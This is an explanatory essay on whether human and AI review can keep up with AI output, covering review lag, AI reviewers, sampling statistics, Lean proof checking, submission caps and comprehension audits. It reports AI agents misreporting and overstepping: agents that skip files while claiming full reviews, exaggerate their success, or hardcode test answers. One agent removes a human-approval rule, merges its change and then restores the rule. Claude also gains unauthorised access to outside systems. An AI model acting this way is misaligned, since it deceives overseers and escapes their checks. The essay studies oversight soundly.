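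OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But the flaw had stayed open for nearly three months, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Kobie (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the slow disclosure in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and agreed that it should have responded better.

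A search of old records can miss cases. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case there, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and they contained no further cases as serious as the four. At one minute per transcript, 100 people reading four hours a day would have needed more than a year of working days to read those 9.2 million.

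### Assessments arrive late too

The speed gap also affects judgements about whole systems. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part about AI systems automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, the date to which its verdict applies.

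METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have heard this privately before November, but the public learned of a possible early warning about 16 weeks late.

A less thorough review wasn't much faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the same report for METR. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but they published it on 20 October, 97 days after 15 July. Similarly, METR (2026) published its review of a February report on 8 May. Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, so an outside review may appear when the next report is nearly due.

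Outside assessors can sometimes be more up to date. On the same day as its November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR extensive access to private data for this assessment, which was at most about five weeks behind. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely more on METR's judgement.

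How much a 16-week lag matters for an AI company depends on how much its models and their uses have changed since the assessment began. A bridge would change little in that time. Readers also can't adjust a verdict of "low" for drift, as they could by adding an allowance to a bound on a defect rate. A developer could avoid the lag by not using a new model until the outside review is finished. This would be approval before action on a larger scale, and at the pace of METR's November review it would keep each new model out of use for about 16 weeks.

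## Can AI reviewers do the reading?

An AI reviewer is a model that examines the output of another model or another copy of itself. A company can run as many copies as it will pay for, and a copy can often finish reading before a change takes effect. AI reviewers could therefore close both the quantity gap and the speed gap, provided they read carefully and notice what is wrong.

AI reviewers can find defects. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested whether a model could spot coding agents that cheat, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program. Compared with human review, the model was highly effective in clear-cut cases.

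Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on old code and found that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. That is a real gain, because the company's checks at the time had missed all of those bugs. But the test covers only bugs that caused visible trouble, and Anthropic doesn't report how many good changes the reviewer would have wrongly flagged. The company also describes the buggy code as its engineers' work, whereas Claude now writes most of its code and may be worse at spotting its own mistakes than people's.

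An AI reviewer may also skip some of the reading. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

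This problem is fairly easy to fix. Smyth and colleagues used a program to work out from the agents' logs which files they had opened, and a company could do the same and reject incomplete reviews. A log can't show whether the agent understood what it opened, though.

### Has AI review eased the load?

People who use AI reviewers like them but still struggle to keep up. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed survey answers from 2,590. Of those they asked, 78 per cent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent thought it had made them faster. Yet 56 per cent found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22 per cent found it easier.

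Newman and colleagues measured in four ways how much each person used or encountered AI review, and none of the measures was linked to less difficulty keeping up. People who had themselves used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16).

AI review probably didn't cause that difficulty. One developer had built a review agent because reviewing all the large changes coming in could have taken eight hours a day, and others with heavy loads may have turned to AI for the same reason. The survey also can't show how much worse the queue would have been without AI, because only 1 per cent of respondents had no experience of AI review, which left hardly anyone to compare the rest with.

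AI reviewers also create work, because someone has to decide whether their comments are right. In the same survey, 89 per cent of developers who answered a question about AI-generated comments said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports similar answers from a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. In the LeadDev survey, 74 per cent said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. While 38 per cent said reviews had slowed down since AI arrived, 25 per cent said they had sped up. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to 45 per cent.

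CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the LeadDev survey and benefits if managers think review is a bottleneck. It has less to gain from the finding that people still double-check such tools.

### A million outputs and 24,400 flags

The arithmetic of flagging explains some of this extra work. Suppose a company's agents produce a million outputs a day, of which 0.5 per cent are defective, and an AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of the defective outputs and 2 per cent of the sound ones. (These numbers are invented.)

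| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Sound | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

People receive 24,400 flags, of which only 18 per cent identify real defects. The AI reviewer wrongly flags just one sound output in 50, but there are 199 sound outputs for every defective one.

At one minute per check and four hours of checking a day, checking the flags still takes only 102 people, compared with 4,167 to check everything. Defects are also much more common among the flags than in the full output, which should weaken the prevalence effect. But people who find that four flags in five are false may start dismissing them. If they recognise only 60 per cent of the real defects among the flags, they will let 1,800 through, more than three times as many as the AI reviewer missed.

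The number of flags also grows with output. Ten million outputs would produce 244,000 flags and need more than 1,000 people to check them. Better agents would only slightly reduce the number of flags, because most flags concern sound work. If the defect rate fell from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, people would still receive 20,440 flags per million outputs, and only 2 per cent of those would identify real defects.

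The company could make the reviewer less sensitive, but the reviewer would then miss more defects. Asking it to reason more thoroughly may not reduce false flags. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make models criticise correct code more often.

The 500 defects that pass are harder to deal with, because the company doesn't know how many there are. Suppose the agents had produced 10,000 defects and the reviewer had caught only 45 per cent of them. It would still have flagged 4,500 real defects, along with about the same number of sound outputs, but 5,500 defects would have passed. Checking every flagged output wouldn't tell the company which situation it was in.

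To distinguish them, people have to check some of the outputs that passed. If 5,500 defects remained, 1,000 random checks of those outputs would find at least one defect more than 99 per cent of the time. If only 500 remained, the same number of checks would find none 60 per cent of the time. By the zero-failure bound, the company would need 2,995 checks with no defects found to show that the defect rate among passed outputs is below 0.1 per cent.

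The substitutes for these checks are all incomplete. Planted defects measure only how well the reviewer detects defects of those kinds. Customers eventually report some of the defects the reviewer missed, but only 22 per cent of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production. A second AI reviewer could read the outputs the first one passed, but it may miss the same defects.

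### When the reviewer shares the writer's mistakes

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of defects and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent will get past both, so 50 defects in the example would pass instead of 500. If the second reviewer misses exactly what the first missed, all 500 will still pass. Whether or not it catches more defects, the second reviewer adds work unless its false flags match the first one's. If the false flags are unrelated, their number rises from 19,900 to about 39,400.

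An AI reviewer can also share mistakes with the model that wrote the output. If both wrongly treat one date format as universal, the first model will write code that fails in some countries, and the reviewer will approve it even after reading it ten times.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so any such measure has to allow for agreement by chance. A simple version is

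similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82 per cent of questions. If they really agree on 94 per cent, their similarity is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67, and each model shares seven of its ten mistakes per 100 questions with the other. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability that each model gave to every answer.

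Nine models then judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Choosing a reviewer from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee independence. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

Those models are now old and the questions came from a test, but later work has found a similar pattern. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, they would agree by chance about a third of the time. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a mistake that fools both writer and reviewer does the same harm whatever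 its cause.

Song also tested whether two different models find more errors than one model reviewing twice. Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, found 56.7 per cent. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own, since the model that wrote the text didn't make them.

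Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used the models' own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 recent competition problems, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the program but could rewrite it. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
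|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes on a second reading. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. Claude's own ten failures were harder, and each model repaired three of them, so here a different model did no better than a second look by the same one. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working programs, which shows the damage false flags can do when a reviewer acts on them without asking anyone.

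No pairing of writer and reviewer did better than Claude writing the programs alone. The numbers are small and the programs short, but in both experiments the reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence. A company that already uses the best available model to write its code can't get a better one to review it. In the LeadDev survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those same agents had written.

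### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

An unreliable reviewer can still help a company estimate its defect rate if the company measures the reviewer's errors. In *two-stage sampling*, a model judges every output and people then judge a random sample. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, applies this to AI evaluation. Count a defective verdict as 1 and a sound verdict as 0. In its simplest form, the estimate is

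defect rate ≈ average AI verdict on all outputs + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) in the sample

The first part uses the whole output but includes the AI reviewer's errors. The second part estimates those errors and removes them. In the example, the AI reviewer flags 2.44 per cent of outputs. If people check 10,000 at random, they can expect to find 199 false flags and five missed defects. The correction is (5 − 199)/10,000, or −1.94 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the true rate of 0.5 per cent.

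This is also the basic idea of *prediction-powered inference*, a family of methods that use a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set of model predictions. If people pick the sample at random and judge it correctly, the estimate is right on average no matter how bad the AI reviewer is, though a bad reviewer makes it less precise.

The loss of precision can be serious when defects are rare. The table shows the approximate margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, for four ways of using 10,000 human checks in the example:

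| How the company uses its checks | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random outputs, human verdicts only | 0.14 |
| Random outputs, with the simple correction above | 0.28 |
| Random outputs, counting each flag as 0.18 of a defect | 0.13 |
| 3,000 random flags and 7,000 random passed outputs | 0.06 |

The simple correction is worse than ignoring the AI reviewer, because the number of false flags varies more from sample to sample than the number of defects does. Counting each flag as 0.18 of a defect, roughly the share of flags that mark real defects, fixes this but is only slightly better than ignoring the reviewer.

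Kim gives a formula for how much the AI verdicts can save. If people alone would need n* checks, then even with unlimited AI verdicts they still need at least

n* × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human verdict and the best prediction of it from the AI verdict. With a ρ² of 0.7, a study that would have needed 200 human ratings needs 65 if a model rates 2,000 items, and never fewer than 60. In the flagging example, ρ² is only about 0.16, so at least 84 per cent of the human checks are still necessary. Kim's method also needs a small trial to estimate ρ², and the answer may differ between kinds of work. Kim cites research in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

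Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The flagging example shows why. The reviewer's wrong verdicts are the defects it misses plus its false flags, and the writer's defects are the ones the reviewer misses plus the ones it catches. If the reviewer makes at least as many wrong verdicts as the writer makes defects, it must have at least as many false flags as catches, so at least half of its flags are false. For rare defects, ρ² is roughly the share of defects caught multiplied by the share of flags that are real, so it can't be much above a half.

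Dorner and colleagues achieved even smaller savings in practice. Their condition is common because assessors most need help with the newest models, and no more accurate model may exist to judge them.

The limit applies when people check all outputs at the same rate. In the last row of the table, they avoid it by checking flagged outputs far more often than passed ones, much as Lin and colleagues did with doubtful wildlife records. About 2,000 checks split this way would give as precise an estimate as 10,000 spread evenly. Most of the 2,000 would still go to passed outputs, where people would find almost nothing. But if a company drops those checks because they seem a waste of time, it loses its only estimate of what the AI reviewer misses.

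Another approach is to estimate the reviewer's error rates first and then work backwards from its flags:

defect rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In the example this is (2.44 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.5 per cent. But if the company believes the false-flag rate is 1.8 per cent instead of 2, the result is 0.73 per cent. Measuring the false-flag rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take nearly 19,000 human checks of sound outputs.

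*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with having people check random answers. Eight models judged one another's answers to a large multiple-choice test, making 56 pairs. Under assumptions that favoured the AI judge, only six pairs would have saved any human labels. On a second test, which included questions with images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 per cent of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking directly. GPT-5.5 got about 81 per cent of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

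*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error rates to pass or fail a model according to whether its failure rate is below a set limit. Its test sets a stricter standard for passing to allow for uncertainty about the judge, which limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model. The test recognises safe models better than human checks alone only if the judge is good enough. All the practical methods compared in the paper, including prediction-powered inference, did clearly worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

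### What models found in 8,600 coding sessions

AI reviewers can at least search more material than people could read. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce had a model read about 8,600 real coding agent sessions from a public collection and its own staff. At ten minutes a session, one person reading four hours a day would have needed well over a year of working days.

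Claude Opus 5 looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened a check on their work without permission. It found severe exaggeration in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions and severe evasion of checks in 1.9 per cent. In one case, an agent removed the rule that a person had to approve its change, merged the change and then put the rule back. If milder cases are included, agents exaggerated in 34.7 per cent of the public sessions. Severe cases of either kind were almost absent from Transluce's own sessions. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in the public sessions, or almost half of them, so the rate for coding agents in general could be quite different.

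Transluce worked to avoid false alarms. Staff read severe cases from a random set of 100 sessions and rewrote the judge's instructions, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it. Transluce did less to find missed cases. The second model reviewed only sessions the judge had flagged as severe, and people checked the verdicts against only a small set of sessions they had labelled themselves. Transluce also found that omissions, such as never starting a required review, were harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge had to check the whole session to see that something was missing.

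Nearly all the public sessions came from Claude models, so Claude was mostly judging models from its own family. Work by Goel and colleagues suggests it might judge them leniently. If it did, the true rates are higher, and people would have to read a random sample of the sessions it passed to find out by how much.

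## What can be done besides reading more of the output?

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a *proof checker* then tests whether every step follows from earlier ones. This is far more reliable than review by an AI. The checker can handle a proof of any length, whoever wrote it, and people have to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. Where no such check exists, an institution can limit how much reaches its reviewers, or test whether the people who approve AI output understand it.

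### Proofs that nobody has to read

In autumn 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs far too long for anyone to read. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow 88 hours after the first agent started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute for four hours every working day would need about 6,500 years to read that much text. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

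In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person more than 50 years to read at a careful code reviewer's pace of 1,200 lines a day. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that volunteers certified it within a day, after dozens of people had compiled it. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude also completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 14 million lines long, in eleven days. A mathematician had begun that project in 2024 on a multi-year grant.

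People can trust these results because the part of Lean that gives the verdict, the *kernel*, is small. Lean's creator says in the slides for a talk called *Lean* that users need to trust only the kernel, not the person or program that wrote the proof. Lean also has several independent kernels, and anyone can write another. If an AI writes a careless or dishonest proof, the kernel rejects it.

Lean has a few loopholes. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) lists these and a few other ways to get a false result accepted. A program can search for all of them, however long the proof is. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), for example, AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem about quantum computation.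 Automatic checks then confirmed that the code had no unfinished steps and that the main theorem relied only on three standard axioms.

### Did the computer check the right theorem?

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. OpenAI also produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of subatomic particles, exists as a mathematical object. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026). A committee of five specialists examined the Lean version. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write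 stronger tests, which the proof passed.

The kernel could not have found this weakness, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones, and by 12 November they had affirmed the proof. Their review was very fast for a proof of this length, but it took the time of five people with rare expertise.

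The Navier–Stokes result also needs a careful reader. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two in which fluid motion can break down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A reader has to notice that force to understand what the agents proved.

Mistakes in formal statements are common. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, compared ways of checking whether a Lean statement matches the original mathematics. Their own method combines AI judges with two mechanical checks. One puts numbers into a formula to see whether it holds, and the other looks for theorems that are empty. The ranges below cover three test sets:

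| Checker | Wrong statements among those it accepted | Correct statements it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9–31% | 1–12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4–16% | 8–18% |
| Mei and Douglas's combined method | 2–9% | 15–45% |

More than half the statements in two of the sets were wrong, so an accepted statement would be more likely to be correct where mistakes are less common. The combined method also sends many more correct statements back to be checked again.

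One mistake was missed by every AI judge. A reference work lists the points where a certain function equals zero in order of their distance from the origin, but the AI's version listed them by horizontal position. No such list can exist, because some of these points lie arbitrarily close to the vertical axis, so none of them comes first. The proof was valid but worthless, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. A mechanical check exposed the mistake by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. The proof still worked, which showed that it did not depend on the conclusion.

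The numerical check found mistakes unrelated to Lean. In one test set, it flagged 41 statements that the set's creators had labelled correct, and all 41 had defects. In most cases, the original mathematical statement in English was false.

The project behind this research is a formal version of a large reference work on mathematical functions. Of its 8,833 numbered equations, the AI agents had stated 1,326 and fully proved 1,142, but only 641 had passed the checks on their meaning. Proofs were therefore accumulating faster than confirmed statements. For a single famous theorem, specialists can study the statement closely. The team behind the quantum theorem, with an author of the original paper, audited the main statement and every definition beneath it, down to Lean's basic terms. In a library of thousands of theorems, statements can be left waiting for review. Thirty-two mathematicians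 who met in October 2026 recommended that subject experts guide such libraries and that formal proof supplement existing practice, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

### How far this works for ordinary code

A programmer can sometimes write a *specification*, a precise description of what a program must do, and have software prove that the program meets it. But specifications are easy to get wrong. If the only rule for a sorting program is that its output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A complete specification for sorting takes two lines, but one for a payment system could be as long as the system's code.

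Most companies rely on tests instead. But when a model writes both the program and its tests, it can misread the request the same way in both. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) gave three Claude models ten programming tasks containing deliberate contradictions. One task was an online checkout with free shipping from $50 and a rule that adding items must never lower the total. With shipping, a $49.99 order costs $54.98, but a $50.00 order costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. All three models detected the contradiction, but each resolved it differently. Each wrote at least 134 tests, and its program passed them all.

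Over the ten tasks, the models' code broke 33 requirements but passed all its own tests. Some violations were unavoidable because the requests contradicted themselves, but a manager who saw only the passing tests wouldn't have known there was a decision to make. Checking whether the models agreed didn't help much either, because all three resolved the planted contradiction the same way in nine of the ten tasks.

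Shashank's alternative has two models turn each requirement into a formal rule without seeing the code or each other's work. Verification software then compares the rules with each other and with the code. Where they conflict, it produces a concrete question for the person who made the request, such as what a $50.00 order should cost. The method exposed nine of the ten planted contradictions before any code existed. It wrongly certified three of the 33 violations, all in one task where both rule-writing models and all three programmers had read an ambiguous phrase the same way.

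In tests on four hardware designs, trusting the checks that AI had written would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements, while Shashank's method certified none. But on the reference designs, it accepted only 31 of 104 formal rules without asking for human review. People answer questions about examples instead of reading code, which is probably quicker per question, but they still have a queue of questions to answer. The tasks were also small, and the strongest proofs don't cover code that uses decimal fractions or much else that commercial software needs.

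Changes to existing programs are a more promising case, because the old program can serve as most of the specification. Software can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and flag any difference that the request doesn't allow. The software company's agents could use this when they reorganise code that should still do the same thing. It would help less with new features, which are meant to change what the program does.

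### Limiting what reaches the reviewers

Nobody has a proof checker for patent applications, court filings or most scientific papers. Naito argues that institutions handling these should limit how much enters review, because adding reviewers works only for a while. Suppose the load W grows by a share g each year and capacity C stays fixed. The load reaches capacity after t years, when W(1 + g)^t = C, which gives

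t = ln(C/W) / ln(1 + g)

Multiplying capacity by κ therefore buys

ln κ / ln(1 + g)

extra years. If load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years, and doubling it again buys another 2.6.

| Annual growth in load | Time bought by doubling capacity | Time bought by ten times the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 24.2 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 100% | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |
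| 200% | 0.6 years | 2.1 years |

The last row is close to what happened at the company that He and colleagues followed, where pull requests tripled in just over a year.

Steady hiring helps little. An institution that starts with twice the capacity it needs, and whose workload grows by 30 per cent a year, runs out of capacity after 2.6 years without hiring. If it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, it runs out after 3.9 years. To keep up for good, it would have to increase its staff by 30 per cent every year. An AI reviewer that permanently removed 95 per cent of the human work would delay the shortfall by 11.4 years at 30 per cent growth, but by less than three years if the workload tripled every year.

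Slowing the growth does more than adding staff. Cutting it from 30 to 15 per cent nearly doubles the time left before overload, and stopping it prevents overload. This argument's weak point is that it assumes growth continues at a constant rate. If growth levels off after five years because people run out of inventions worth patenting, adding enough staff could prevent overload.

Naito first proposes capping the time reviewers spend, such as at 100 hours a week for a team of examiners. Unfinished work waits until the next week. Submitters get an allowance, and a computer scores each submission by counting things such as pages, claims and references. Each count that exceeds the usual figure for the field multiplies the score, so in the simplest version an application with twice the usual pages and three times the usual claims scores six. Counting avoids the need to judge quality, which would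 either take up reviewers' time or depend on an AI that makes mistakes.

Submissions over the allowance or with a high score need an extra step before they can join the queue. Naito's example is waiting at an office that checks identity, for perhaps two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the limit. Everyone who waits loses time, whereas a fee high enough to deter a large company would shut out many individuals. Someone filing thousands of nearly worthless applications would probably give up. But if an application is worth $10,000, waiting costs $30 an hour and the multiplier is two, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the applicant. Naito doesn't recommend this version, and offers it only to show that a mechanism with the right properties is possible.

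The cap protects the reviewers' attention, but it can't keep the queue short. If demand keeps compounding, the institution has to turn away or delay a growing share of it. In Naito's simulations, the combined scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and better tools alone. In the median case, half of demand still exceeded capacity by the tenth year, compared with 82 per cent without the scheme.

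Those figures depend on numbers Naito assumed, because nobody has tried the scheme. If the score halves the load at first but its effect wears off within five years, the scheme does better than hiring in only 20 per cent of simulations and worse in 31 per cent. Applicants can ask an AI to rewrite a document to get under any limit, and Naito thinks they might learn to beat the score within a year or two. The limit on the number of submissions seems more robust, at least in fields where volume grows fast.

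The scheme would also make it harder for some people to use institutions they depend on. Waiting is hardest for people who are disabled, live far away or can't spare the time, and richer applicants can pay someone to wait for them. Some laws require decisions within a reasonable time, and access to a court is a right. Naito replies that overloaded institutions already ration review, only less visibly, through delays and cursory checks. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that rationing review openly treats people better.

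Some institutions limit how much people can submit or charge more for longer submissions. In 2026 arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim beyond the 15th and each page beyond the 35th. After it introduced higher claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, so the fees may have reduced the work less than they reduced the number of claims. In 2007 the American patent office adopted a rule allowing 25 claims per application as of right, but withdrew it two years later after a court challenge.

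A company that runs its own agents faces none of these legal problems. The software company could tell its agents to submit only 30 pull requests a day, the number its reviewers can read carefully. It would give up 85 per cent of its output. It would also have to limit the number of lines, because otherwise the agents could fit the same 40,000 lines into 30 pull requests of about 1,300 lines each.

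### Examining the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test whether people at AI companies still understand what their agents build. They cite an experiment in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly faster.

Their *comprehension audits* sample contributions, not lines of code. A contribution is a piece of research or development that someone is accountable for, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. It may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they look important or poorly reviewed. They study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that the team has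 no time to catch up on the work.

The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer. At least one of them must understand each important aspect of the work, and must have understood it when the team approved the work. The standard is highest for the design, how the code behaves and how the team reached its decisions. For experimental results, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.

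The auditors then give one of three grades:

| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team understands every aspect that the auditors examined well enough | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a less critical part, or an expert has left | The team must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | The team doesn't understand something important | The company pauses release of anything that depends on the work |

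The pause covers internal use as well as public release, and lasts until the team shows that it understands the work. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. If a team doesn't meet the auditors in time, its work goes on hold too.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

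| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

As with other random samples, the number of audits needed doesn't rise with the amount of output, but it does rise if auditors miss failures. If 10 per cent of contributions would fail and auditors recognise only half of those failures, it takes 45 audits instead of 22 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

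Short notice, follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers make it harder for teams to pass by cramming or by getting answers from an AI. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to protect staff from punishment after a failure, to reduce the temptation to cheat and to avoid scapegoating people who were under pressure to delegate. Such protection may be hard to provide in practice, since a team that holds up a major release will be unpopular whatever the policy is.

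Keeping the auditors independent is a bigger problem. An auditor who depends on the company for income or access has a reason to pass its teams, and competition gives the company a reason to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a legal requirement under which companies can't choose their own auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside assessors access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

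Some researchers would rather let AI check AI and drop the requirement for human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate. That seems right for now, but their own proposal also lacks evidence, because nobody has tried a comprehension audit. They suggest a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, which would take two outside auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. The company would not have to pause anything.

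If the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were too lenient. The auditors could partly resolve this by also giving the test to people who hadn't worked on the project. If they passed too, the test would be too easy.

An audit can show whether anyone could recognise and repair a fault once it caused trouble, which a sample of the code can't. Passing one doesn't show that the work is correct, because a team can understand its design perfectly and still have overlooked a faulty line in one of 300 pull requests.

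### Was reading every line the right safeguard?

Some engineers think companies shouldn't try to preserve line-by-line review. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that such review was a poor solution even before AI. Laycock was replying to Houck, who worries that teams without code review will understand less and less of their own software.

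Laycock shares that worry but thinks review comes too late to help, because the important decisions have already been made by the time a colleague sees a finished change. Laycock would have engineers design together and work in pairs, so that they share knowledge while they are still deciding what to build. Software would check whatever it can test reliably, such as formatting and known security problems. People would review only exceptional changes, such as those that affect the basic design or a sensitive security boundary, could do widespread damage, or leave the team unsure. Laycock also opposes simply replacing the reviewer with an AI, because that speeds up the old process without anyone asking what it was for.

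The evidence on code inspection partly supports this view, since people reading code usually miss more than half of the defects even at ordinary volumes. But Laycock gives no data showing that teams working this way have fewer defects or understand their systems better. Pairing and design sessions also take time from experienced engineers, who are already short of it. They may still be a better use of that time than reviewing more code, because one design decision can shape hundreds of pull requests.

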